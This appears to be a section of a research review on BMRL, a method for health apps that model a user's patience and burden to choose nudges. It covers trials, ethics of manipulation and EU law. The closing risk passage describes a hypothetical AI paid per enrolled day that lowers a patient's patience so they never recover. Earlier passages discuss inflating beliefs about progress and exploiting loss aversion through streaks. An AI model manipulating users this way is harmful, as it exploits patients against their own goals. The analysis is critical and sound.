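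In a study with 1,600 people and 16,000 games, players with this support did about 30 percent better than players without it. They also did over 2 percent better than the AI alone, which itself did far better than unaided players. The system had learned how much freedom helps people on average, but nothing about why they make mistakes.

This result challenges BMRL's claim that an AI needs a model of the person, but the conditions made it easier to do without one. People played the same short game thousands of times, so the system had many chances to experiment. It also removed some of their options, whereas an app cannot remove a patient's option of skipping the exercises.

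In a Harvard study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients with an AI's help. According to a 2026 account from Harvard's engineering school, a reinforcement-learning system decided each time whether to show the AI's full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It based the decision on the person's skill, the AI's confidence and the person's *need for cognition* (how much they enjoy analytical thinking).

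The researchers ran two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people whose help was optimised for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always received a recommendation with an explanation. The system adapted to traits the researchers had measured beforehand with a test and a questionnaire, and did not try to change those traits. This supports measuring a few traits directly in BMRL where possible, instead of inferring everything from behaviour.

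The study also included a version optimised for long-term learning. This aim can conflict with immediate accuracy, since withholding an answer may teach someone more but lead to a mistake today. BMRL's AI faces no such conflict because the person it models never learns, but a real app might have to choose between getting the patient to complete today's session and helping them manage without the app.

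### From a hundred clicks to months of exercise

These experiments altered rewards, moves, options or advice, and none set out to change how heavily people discount the future. Epstein and colleagues' weight-loss trial did reduce discounting over six months, but everyone in the treatment group followed the same programme, which was not chosen using a model of the person. The evidence that discounting can change and the evidence that models can choose good interventions come from separate experiments, and BMRL depends on both being true at once.

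The successful systems also had far more data than a health app would. The network in Dezfouli and colleagues' study learned from 484 people who each made 100 choices, and the chess model learned from hundreds of millions of positions. The pattern-based program needed no training data, but it received 100 choices from a participant in one session. A patient who decides once a day whether to exercise needs more than three months to make 100 choices, and may have quit or recovered by then. BMRL's small human model is meant for this shortage of data, so experiments with plentiful data cannot show whether its eleven parameters are enough.

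A direct test would use the same set of messages for every patient and vary only how the app chooses among them. The app would use a chainworld fitted to the individual for one group, and a simple rule, such as sending a message after every skipped day, for another group. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' result is a good reason to include the simple rule and to design it carefully.

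## Field trials in health apps

Nobody seems to have published a field trial of BMRL. Nofshin wrote in 2025 that a study was under way to test whether the framework leads to measurably better behaviour. Its participants are language learners, who are easier to recruit than physical-therapy patients and, like them, put in effort now for a reward much later. Nofshin's publication list from November 2025 has no report of the results, and none appear to have come out since. In *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) rate algorithms from level 0, for those tested only in simulation, to level 5, for those built into products. On the published evidence, BMRL is at level 0.

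### Step goals fitted to each walker

The closest field test is of a step-counting app called CalFit. Its method resembles the one Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017) set out in *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents*, with a weight-loss programme as the main example:

1. Write down a model of how a person decides how much to eat and walk each day, trading tomorrow's weight against today's effort. The terms of this trade-off, which the researchers call the person's motivational state, differ between people and change over time.
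2. Estimate them from the person's past behaviour, along with how strongly the person responds to step goals and counselling.
3. Use the fitted model to set goals and share out a limited number of counselling sessions, then repeat the last two steps as new data arrive.

The person in this model looks only one period ahead, and the programme does not try to make them more far-sighted. It can change their motivational state, however, and part of that change carries over to later days, whereas an intervention in BMRL wears off after one step. Mintz and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate and that the incentives approach the best possible ones. Their weight-loss results come from simulations, in which the method cut the programme's costs by up to 60 percent without making it less effective.

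CalFit uses only step goals. Each week it refits its model to the person's whole record and picks the goals that should lead to the most steps in future. In the model, reaching a goal today makes the person more likely to reach later ones, so a goal that is too hard also lowers their chance of reaching later goals.

*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes a ten-week trial of the app with 64 staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In the first week everyone had the same goals, which rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps a day. The researchers then randomly assigned 34 people to personalised goals and 30 to a fixed goal of 10,000.

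| | Personalised goals | Fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily steps by week 10 | −390 | −1,350 |
| Share of goals reached, week 1 | 71% | 74% |
| Share of goals reached, week 10 | 34% | 19% |

The difference between the groups was 960 steps a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 90 to 1,830, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Both groups were walking less by the end than in the first week. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the novelty of the app and its early goals had pushed that week's steps above normal. Without a measurement from before the app, it is unclear whether personalised goals made people walk more than they usually did.

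Most of the difference also appeared late. In the adjusted weekly averages, the personalised group was about 160 steps ahead in the first week and about 210 ahead on average over the next nine, but 1,080 ahead in the tenth. Zhou and colleagues attribute the divergence to people's enthusiasm wearing off. This is plausible and would mean that personalisation helps most when people need it most, but a longer trial is needed to show whether the gap lasts.

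The trial also doesn't show that the model was responsible. The personalised goals averaged less than 10,000 steps, and a much simpler rule could also have lowered them. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier trials that set each day's goal at the 60th percentile of the last ten days' steps, a level the person had exceeded on about four of those days, and paid people for reaching it. In one, people gained 1,130 more daily steps over six months than people with a fixed goal of 10,000. In an earlier simulation, almost half of the simulated participants lost at least 5 percent of their weight with the model, compared with about a quarter with the percentile rule, but the CalFit trial didn't compare the two. If the model's real advantage over the percentile rule were 300 steps a day, a trial of the same design would need roughly 1,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

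A model also needs varied data to learn from. In the JustWalk study, covered by the review *Smartphone-Based Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, researchers varied each person's daily goal almost randomly, from their usual number of steps to two and a half times that. This let them observe how the same person responded to easy and hard goals. Daily steps rose by about 2,650 in the first 16 days, but participants also earned points towards gift cards, and the increase was relative to their own earlier walking.

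### Systems that do not model the person's reasons

HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, and Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth, learn when a message is likely to help. Like most learning systems in health apps, they don't try to work out why a person acts. According to *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, recently deployed systems of this kind use *contextual bandits*, reinforcement-learning methods that choose the action with the best immediate result in the present situation, as if the choice had no effect on later situations.

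The usual method is Thompson sampling. The system keeps a range of plausible values for a message's effect in each context, draws one at random, and sends the message if the drawn value is favourable. The system tries both sending and not sending while the range is wide, then settles on whichever works better as the range narrows.

Gazi and colleagues, including Susan Murphy, who co-authored the main BMRL papers, explain why learning is difficult in health apps. An app has few chances to try messages on each person, and data from an earlier trial are only partly useful because the new users are different people, and technology and daily life may have changed. A bandit algorithm needs less data than a method that also learns how each message affects later days. Designers can reduce the need further by pooling data from many users.

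Bandits ignore the future, but this may matter less than it seems. In BMRL's worked example, the best policy is to intervene at s_1 and s_2, the two states where a message changes whether the person exercises that day. A bandit given the person's state and a reward for each exercise session would learn to intervene in the same two states. Because BMRL's interventions wear off after one step, planning ahead changes the AI's choice mainly when messages are heavily penalised or the AI can send only a few. In this example, the main advantage of a human model is that it could predict a message's effect at s_1 from what happened at s_2, while a simple bandit would have to try both.

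Designers add some protection against sending too many messages. Some systems treat recent messages as part of the context. Oralytics takes its measure of brushing quality and subtracts a penalty for burdening the user. These adjustments serve the same purpose as a model of habituation, but the designers choose them by hand.

The reward can also be a poor measure of success. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app that prompts people to choose food with less salt. The app cannot detect what they eat, so its reward is whether they use it soon after a notification. If the programme works, by the last month people may choose low-salt food without opening the app, and the algorithm would count this as failure. The designers accepted this because they also had to allow for habituation and burden. An app for shoulder exercises would have the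 same problem.

The evidence that these systems work is encouraging but varies in kind. Gazi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has shown promise in several recent trials, including the Oralytics trial. But a trial that compares adaptive messages with no messages cannot show that the adaptation helped. Larger trials are beginning to appear. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento, 2026) reports a large randomised trial and was accepted by the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in August.

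### Choosing a technique or writing a better message

Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, separated the choice of technique from the wording of the message. Each day for 28 days, participants reported their mood and stress, answered short psychological questions and wrote a few lines about their situation, then received one message encouraging physical activity. The message used one of four techniques: tracking one's own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the harm of inactivity, or making comparisons with other people. The system randomly picked one of five ways of producing the message, and participants rated the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

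| Who chose the technique | Who wrote the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Psychologists (fixed text) | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Psychologists (fixed text) | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages and ratings | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

Messages from the language model scored about a point higher than the fixed texts, and letting the bandit choose the technique made no significant difference to their scores. The bandit also did little better than chance with the fixed texts. It had little data to learn from, since participants rated only 941 messages in total and the bandit with fixed texts sent 191 of them.

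The language model could respond to what people had written and the fixed texts could not, an advantage that has little to do with technique. One participant complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." BMRL leaves the content of a message to specialists, but this suggests that good wording may matter more than choosing what the message should target. However, a message that people find helpful may not make them exercise, and Hofer and colleagues compared only the ratings. Most of the participants were also young adults at a university.

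### Habituation

An early HeartSteps trial contradicts BMRL's assumption that people never get used to messages. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* cites this trial, by Klasnja and colleagues (2019), on that point. For six weeks, the app decided at random up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion to each of 44 adults. At the start of the study, a suggestion added 167 steps over the next half hour, or 66 percent. Averaged over the whole study, it added 35 steps, or 14 percent, which was not quite statistically significant. The app did not yet learn from people's responses, so the decline was in the effect of the suggestions themselves.

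*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* proposes a model that can represent such a decline. Each person has a capacity for engaging with treatment, x, which changes from day to day:

next x = a × x + b (if prompted) + c (if the person follows the prompt) + noise

The probability of following a prompt is 1/(1 + exp(−(x + μ))), where μ depends on the treatment. With a = 0.5, b = −0.4, c = 0.6, μ = −0.5 and no noise, someone with x = 0 has a 38 percent probability of following the first prompt. The probability for the next day's prompt rises to 43 percent if they follow the first and falls to 29 percent if they ignore it. After a second ignored prompt, it falls to 25 percent. With these values, a prompt raises the person's capacity on average only if they follow it more than two-thirds of the time. Daily prompts would therefore reduce this person's capacity, whereas in the basic BMRL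 model they would do no harm beyond the AI's own penalty.

To find plausible parameter values, the researchers fitted the model to data from a real trial in which 16 office workers received random hourly prompts to stand up or take a short walk. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that prompts reduce later engagement, that prompts to walk reduce it more than prompts to stand, and that following a prompt increases it.

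In the rest of the study, the researchers simulated 100 patients who received daily treatment recommendations for two years. For about 30 to 40 percent of these patients, a fixed or short-sighted policy was close to the best possible. For the patients on whom each method did worst, the new algorithm's losses were a third to a half of those of the next best method. But the simulation gave the app each patient's exact capacity, which nobody had measured in the trial, and the researchers did not use the trial to check their model against others. The simulations therefore show how much planning could help if people tire and recover as the model assumes.

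### Dropout

Of the 93 people who enrolled in Hofer and colleagues' study, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 answered the final questionnaire. Those 54 rated about 62 percent of the messages they could have received. In the CalFit trial, 31 of the 64 participants went at least a week without using the app.

Both studies paid people for taking part, so dropout in ordinary use is probably worse. Baumel and colleagues (2019) found that, for the typical app among 93 mental-health apps, 3.9 percent of users were still active on day 15 and 3.3 percent on day 30. Most people who leave therefore do so in the first two weeks, before an app has much data on them. In a chainworld, each person has a constant chance of quitting on a skipped day, but a group can still show this pattern if that chance differs between people and those most likely to quit leave first.

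BMRL's assumption that quitting is permanent is too strict for some users. Only four people missed the CalFit trial's final session, far fewer than had gone a week without using the app. Someone who stops opening an app may be on holiday, busy or bored, and may still respond to a message later.

*Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, a field study of a Dutch health app, included only people who had been members for at least four weeks, so that they could answer questions about their step goals. This is sensible for a survey, but the study's findings may not apply to people who stop using the app in the first month, the group it is most important for BMRL to reach.

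### The average effect of a nudge

Using a model of a person to choose interventions can help only if some of the interventions work on at least some people. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of episodic future thinking on discounting.

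Much of this effect may come from publication bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same results in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.14. At that size, the average person who received a nudge would do better than only about 52 percent of those who did not. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results go unpublished, so the estimate is uncertain.

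Another way to avoid the problem is to look at trials whose results are available whether or not they were published. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The units' nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The units' effect was small but clearly above zero.

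The average effect could be close to zero even if nudges had large effects on some people, and choosing the right person and moment would then be especially valuable. The average would also be close to zero if most nudges did very little for anyone, in which case no method of choosing among them would help much. These meta-analyses mostly cover single decisions, such as whether to accept a default, so they provide little evidence about a message that arrives every day for weeks.

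## Ethics: when changing a person's parameters is legitimate

Nofshin and colleagues set out a few conditions for using BMRL on real people. The AI must not manipulate anyone. It should help only people who already have a long-term goal, and it must not change that goal. Designers should also consider fairness between groups while the AI learns and personalises. The paper states these conditions in one short passage and does not explain how to meet them, so it matters how far the mathematics already enforces them.

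### What the mathematics enforces

The designer puts a goal state in every human MDP. When the person reaches it, the AI earns the same reward whether they value recovery at 10 or at 1. Suppose someone on the chain from the worked example values recovery at 1, the same as quitting. With a γ of 0.5 and one session to go, exercising is worth −0.5 to them, so they skip. Removing the whole burden would raise this to 0.5, and they would exercise. If the penalty for intervening were small, the AI's best policy would be to remove the burden, even though this person hardly cares about recovering.

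The ban on changing the goal holds in the basic model only because the AI's two levers act on discounting and burden. Nothing in the AI's reward enforces it. Nofshin and colleagues mention raising the goal's reward as another way to motivate people. The person would then keep the same goal but want it more, so the condition needs to specify whether it protects only the choice of goal or also how much the goal matters.

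People in the model cannot change the goal themselves either. A patient who decides after three weeks that they can live with a stiff shoulder enters the same disengagement state as one who gives up in frustration, and in the simulations the AI loses 50 in both cases. A designer could add a separate state for people who have reconsidered, but would have to choose its reward carefully. With a reward of 0 for that state, the AI would do better if someone at s_1 changed their mind than if it helped them recover, because recovery is worth about −2 to it.

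The formalism does not define manipulation. The person observes the AI's interventions, but they can see a badge without knowing its purpose or whether there will be another tomorrow. The modelled person wrongly expects every badge to return, so a smaller one is enough to persuade them. An app that offered the smaller badge without saying whether it would return would be relying on that misunderstanding.

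An AI can treat groups unfairly even if it has no information about them. Very short-sighted people tend to need help for longer, so an AI that incurs a large penalty for each intervention would abandon them first, as it abandons the person at s_1 when the penalty is 30. If losing income makes people discount more steeply, as one of the discounting experiments suggests, poorer patients could get the least help.

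### Is impatience a mistake?

Calling a discount factor maladapted suggests that the person has a true level of patience and has fallen below it. Many welfare economists reason similarly. They treat some choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without error, and measure welfare by those reconstructed preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this method, which they call preference purification after a phrase of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman's list of flaws that distort preferences includes myopia.

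The critique starts from choices that vary for no good reason. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, but at $7.12 when they already owned it. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. In both cases the choices conflict, but we can't tell from that which choice was the mistake.

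The usual answer is to ask what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. When Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria, he takes whichever is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he can take the more prominent item, as Joe does, without making an error, so removing Joe's errors, which is called purification, would not uncover a stable preference. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that this picture has no known psychological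 foundation.

The argument also applies to discounting. A SuperReasoner with a bad shoulder would know how much each session will hurt and how much the joint will improve, and could stick to any plan. But he could not use any of this to decide whether a reward one step away should count for 0.5 or 0.8 of its value.

BMRL has a partial defence, because Nofshin and colleagues define "maladapted" relative to the person's stated goal, not an ideal γ. But this definition doesn't identify γ as the parameter at fault. Three sessions from the goal, the impatient person would exercise if their γ were 0.6 instead of 0.5, if the burden were 0.65 instead of 1, or if they valued recovery at 15 instead of 10. Any of these changes is compatible with the stated goal. The parameters together keep the person from recovering, and the designer decides which one to call maladapted.

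Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of such models, which they call regularisation. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may fit a model with consistent preferences to the patient's inconsistent survey answers, without claiming that the patient had those preferences all along. An AI could likewise use a chainworld only to predict behaviour. Intervening would then need a separate justification, most naturally the person's own request for help.

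They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. A patient who believes that effective exercises are useless is making this kind of mistake, because the belief is factually wrong, but there is no fact about which γ is right.

Despite this critique, someone could still hold that people have true preferences that sometimes depend on context. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection about inner rational agents and four others. But even if each patient has a true γ, an app would still need a way to find it.

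### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a nudge is that it should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which chooses the route but not the destination. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means, not ends. One of his examples, Luke, could be a user of a BMRL app. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, and he is glad when his doctor texts him.

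Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" has two meanings. It can refer to what people would judge if they made no errors, which again assumes an inner rational agent. Or it can refer to what people actually acknowledge, as when dinner guests thanked Thaler for taking away a bowl of nuts they couldn't stop eating. Sugden accepts nudges that meet the second standard, but he suspects that few people explain their unhealthy habits as failures of self-control.

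To show the alternatives, he imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who usually chooses cake despite knowing what dieticians advise. Similar answers from people who skip their shoulder exercises might look like this:

| Reason for skipping | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "I always mean to do them, but I can't face it when the time comes." | A self-control problem |
| "A stiff shoulder doesn't bother me much." | A low value for the goal |
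| "My shoulder won't get better whatever I do." | A low believed chance of progress |
| "I'll do them properly from next month." | Postponement, which hyperbolic discounting might explain |
| "Nobody I know does all their exercises." | Following other people, which the chainworld leaves out |

All of these people could have the same attendance record, but only the first admits to acting against their own judgement. An app that treated them all as short-sighted would therefore overrule the judgement of most of them.

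Sunstein tested Sugden's suspicion by asking about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control. About 70 percent agreed, though most only "somewhat", and 22 percent disagreed. The question mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving, so a problem with any one of these was enough reason to agree. The survey suggests that many people admit to some weakness of will, but it doesn't suggest that they would give it as the reason for a particular habit. Sugden (2017) defended his original claim in a reply.

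The two agree about people who acknowledge a self-control problem and welcome help with it. This makes BMRL easier to justify than many government nudges, since someone who installs an app because they keep skipping therapy has more or less asked for help. A designer could check this by asking new users why they skip therapy.

The basic model assumes exponential discounting, so it cannot represent a person who acts against their own judgement. An exponential discounter who gives up would have agreed with that decision in advance. A hyperbolic discounter's preference can reverse as a temptation gets closer, so they could agree beforehand to receive messages when that happens. Modelling people as hyperbolic discounters would therefore help justify an intervention as well as predict its effect.

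### Goals from doctors, employers and past selves

In Shin and colleagues' example, a doctor recommended the exercise routine. The patient may want a healed shoulder without accepting daily exercise as the way to get it. They may also want the healed shoulder partly because of how the doctor described it. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he would lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he would lose by having it. He is content either way, so his own judgement does not settle which advice was better. Sunstein concludes that in such cases we should examine the person's welfare directly, or look at what informed people usually choose.

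Software can also claim a doctor's authority. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl et al., 2026) cites a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, 59 percent of which presented themselves as medical experts. As of September 2024, none had approval under European, American or Australian medical device regulations. A goal that a patient adopts on such a chatbot's advice needs more scrutiny than one the patient already had.

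When an employer intervenes, the person may never have had the goal. Sunstein's example is Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches and knew what she was eating. After her employer moved the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she chose salad and liked it. Sunstein considers her later approval relevant but not entirely comforting, and he recalls the last lines of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. Gretchen would not meet Nofshin and colleagues' conditions for a suitable user of BMRL, however pleased she was afterwards. An employee who states a health goal only because their employer expects one is not clearly suitable either.

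If the goal came from the person's past self, the main question is whether they still hold it. Sugden's imaginary Jane might say that she has resolved not to eat cake very often but doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. She values spontaneity, so she is not confessing to weakness. An app could respect this by asking users now and then whether they still want the goal, but not right after showing them a persuasive message, and by making it easy to say no.

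### The levers one by one

Beliefs about the exercises are the clearest case, because an app can compare them with the truth. In the default settings of Shin and colleagues, each session has a 0.6 chance of bringing progress, γ is 0.6, the burden is −1 and the goal is worth 10. The table shows how much people with different beliefs expect to gain by pursuing the goal, compared with 0 for giving up.

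| Believed chance of progress | Two levels from the goal | Three levels from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too low) | −2.17 (skip) | −2.46 (skip) |
| 0.6 (true) | 1.80 (exercise) | −0.46 (skip) |
| 0.9 (too high) | 3.83 (exercise) | 1.13 (exercise) |

An underconfident person two levels from the goal will exercise once the app corrects their belief. At three levels, an accurate belief isn't enough, and the app can get them to exercise only by making them overconfident. They then expect to gain 1.13 but lose 0.46 on average, judged by their own γ and values. Shin and colleagues' app earns the same reward in both cases, but a designer could stop it from raising the person's belief above the best available estimate of the truth. This limit would also have to cover true but selective evidence, such as a progress graph that appears only after good weeks.

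Imagining the future involves no false statement if the scene is realistic, but it can mislead if, for instance, someone pictures a complete recovery when a partial one is more likely. In the weight-loss trial by Epstein and colleagues, participants wrote their own scenes and linked them to healthy decisions, so they had a good idea of the exercise's purpose. A subtler problem is the vividness of the scenes. Infante and colleagues explain the workers' afternoon snacks by suggesting that hunger makes the thought of eating more vivid. Future thinking also relies on vivid imagination, but in favour of the later reward. If vividness distorts the choice of a snack, it may also distort the choice of the later reward, but the difference is that the patient has asked for help with the latter.

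The message that Shin and colleagues suggest for raising γ needs more care. It contrasts skipping today and losing shoulder mobility in the future with exercising today and regaining it. It omits the effort of the session and the relief of a day off. It also exaggerates, since in their model a skipped day never weakens the joint and carries only a 10 percent chance of quitting. An honest message would be that one missed session matters little but many would prevent recovery.

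Streaks make quitting worse without making recovery any better. In the model, a person three levels from the goal who has an accurate belief and would rather stop will exercise anyway if losing the streak feels worse than about −2.1. They then expect −0.46 from continuing, when they could have had 0 by quitting without a streak, so the app has made them worse off by their own present values. With a γ of 0.9, pursuing the goal is worth 2.68, and the streak appears to help them. Unless the person has asked for this kind of pressure, it is hard to justify, because it depends on deciding that the more patient valuation is the right one. Shin and colleagues also suggest reminding people that they will never regain full mobility if they quit. In the model this changes the same parameter as a streak, but if the claim is true, the patient learns about a real loss, whereas the app itself created the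 streak.

A badge adds something pleasant without taking anything away, so it needs less justification, as long as the app makes clear whether the badge will be available again. Plans for when and how to exercise are also easy to defend, because the patient makes them and can see how they reduce the effort of starting.

### Bypassing reason, hiding influence and exploiting weakness

Theories of manipulation differ on several of these interventions. Hausman and his co-author Brynn Welch, whose view Infante and colleagues discuss, focus on whether an intervention is rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations. An accurate progress graph meets this standard, but a vivid scene is more doubtful because it may change someone's choice without giving them a new reason. Infante and colleagues object that this view also relies on an inner agent who responds only to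 reasons, which no real patient does.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead regard manipulation as hidden influence. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), they define online manipulation as changing people's decisions by deception or trickery, which may affect the options people perceive or how they perceive them. On this view, neither a scene the patient knowingly writes nor an openly explained streak is manipulative. But the AI's timing might be, since a patient who sees an encouraging message may not realise that the AI sent it because it predicted they were about to skip.

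Another approach is to judge an influence by whether it exploits a weakness. Streaks look worst by this standard, because they probably work through the same loss aversion that more than doubled the value of the coffee mug. Future thinking looks better because it reduces impatience instead of exploiting it, but this defence again assumes that a low γ is a weakness, and the person should decide whether it is.

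The AI's ability to personalise makes hidden influence and exploitation more serious. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that, with enough data about people, algorithms can target individuals with the input most likely to sway them. In a 2017 article on what she calls the hypernudge, the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that a system that continually adjusts to each user's data is more powerful and harder to scrutinise than a cafeteria display, which customers and critics can inspect because it is the same for everyone. Yeung also doubts that consenting once to a privacy notice protects people, because they cannot foresee how the system will use their data.

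BMRL's best policies fit her description closely, since the AI intervenes only where it predicts that doing so will change the person's decision. The small model of the person offers some protection, because an app could show patients its estimates of their patience and burden and let them object. This would be harder with a neural network trained on thousands of other people. But showing the estimates would not stop an operator with other aims from misusing them.

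### Nudging or boosting

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudging with *boosting*, which aims to improve people's competence to make their own choices. One test is to stop the intervention. The effect of a nudge should then disappear, while someone who has learned a skill can keep using it. Boosts also need the person's cooperation, so they are easier to refuse than nudges.

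In the basic BMRL model, every intervention wears off after one step, so the model cannot represent a boost. The AI's reward doesn't favour independence either, except that the AI avoids the penalty for later messages if the person no longer needs them. The same exercise could be used to nudge or to boost. An app that shows a patient their imagined scene whenever they are about to skip is nudging them, while teaching them to imagine the future whenever they are tempted is closer to boosting. In the trial by Epstein and colleagues, people who had practised for six months discounted the future somewhat less even without a reminder, which suggests they may have acquired a skill.

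Boosting respects people's ability to choose, but it can also change them more. A lasting rise in γ might affect how a patient saves, works and spends time with friends, as well as whether they do their exercises. The patient would have to agree to that wider change as well as to receiving help with their shoulder.

Sunstein replies to such contrasts that many nudges are educative and already strengthen people's capacity to choose. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI systems go further and ask people questions instead of steering them along a set path. A therapy app might ask someone who skipped yesterday's session what got in the way. Answering could help them find their own solution, and the AI would learn more about the person's burden and beliefs than it could from the skipped session alone.

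### Consent and disclosure

People can consent to an app without knowing how it influences them, so a designer also has to decide how much to disclose. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends telling users when a system's outputs are meant to influence their decisions. It also recommends that organisations define the difference between legitimate influence and manipulation for their own setting, prevent personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and collect complaints. For a BMRL app, useful disclosure would explain what each kind of message is for, that the AI chooses when to send it, and which traits the AI estimates.

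A nudge can still work when people know about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), using default answers on a hypothetical form about medical care near the end of life. They told some people about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) studied a default contribution to climate protection and found that telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

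These experiments involved a single decision, and a default may work partly because changing it takes effort. Someone who reads every morning that a message is meant to make them more patient might come to resent it. The meta-analysis by Rösch and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It found that future thinking affected discounting even in the studies whose purpose participants could most easily guess.

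Disclosure should affect the levers differently. An accurate graph would still work, and a scene that the patient wrote would probably keep much of its effect. But if an app admitted that it was exaggerating the chance of progress to 0.9, people would be unlikely to believe the figure. If it told the impatient person, three sessions from the goal, that today's badge would not return tomorrow, the badge would have to reduce the burden by 0.59 instead of 0.34. Designers could reject any intervention that works only while the patient misunderstands it.

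### What European law prohibits

The first ban in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique also materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

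The requirement of harm leaves a gap between the law and the ethical conditions for BMRL. An app that deliberately told patients the chance of progress was 0.9 would be using a deceptive technique that could change their decisions. But if the only result were some extra exercise and a healthier shoulder, the ban would probably not apply. It would be more likely to apply if the app persuaded someone with a painful joint to keep exercising until they injured it.

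The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. EPR, the European Platform for Rehabilitation, highlights this ban. It too applies only if the practice distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Impatience is not a listed vulnerability, so an app that exploited someone's low γ would come under this ban only if their impatience resulted from one of the listed conditions. However, many rehabilitation patients are old or disabled, so designers of apps for them would need to take particular care.

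Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and supports an informed choice. They also discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and do not treat the discomfort of quitting as significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the Commission only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the bans.

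A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, states that the bans should not affect medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. A shoulder app that a clinic prescribed with the patient's informed consent would fit this description well, but an employer's wellness app might not.

Other rules apply to software that Article 5 permits. Marsfeldt and colleagues studied a chatbot for stroke survivors that answers questions, monitors recovery and nudges patients to follow medical advice. They explain that its legal status depends heavily on its intended purpose, just as the same wooden stick can be part of an ice lolly or a medical device for holding down the tongue. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device of class IIa or higher, which includes software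 that informs treatment decisions. High-risk systems require risk management, logging and human oversight. Most other chatbots must disclose that they are AI. They do not have to disclose that the AI is meant to make users more patient, although users would need to know this to give informed consent to BMRL.

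## Risks: optimising against a person who can be changed

BMRL's AI helps people recover because its designer rewards it for their recovery. A company that charges by the day could instead reward it for every day a patient stays enrolled, without changing the rest of the method. The worked example can illustrate what the AI would then do, although this version does not come from the BMRL papers.

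### An app that earns by the day

At s_4, one session from the goal, the person with a γ of 0.5 exercises without help, recovers and leaves. The company collects one more day's payment.

Suppose the AI can also lower γ, perhaps with messages about how pleasant an evening off would be. At a γ of 0.1, exercising is worth −1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0 and giving up is worth about 0.01, so the person skips the session. If the AI repeats the message every day, they never exercise. They have a 10 percent chance of quitting on each skipped day, so they stay for ten days on average, which raises the AI's expected number of paid days from one to about ten.

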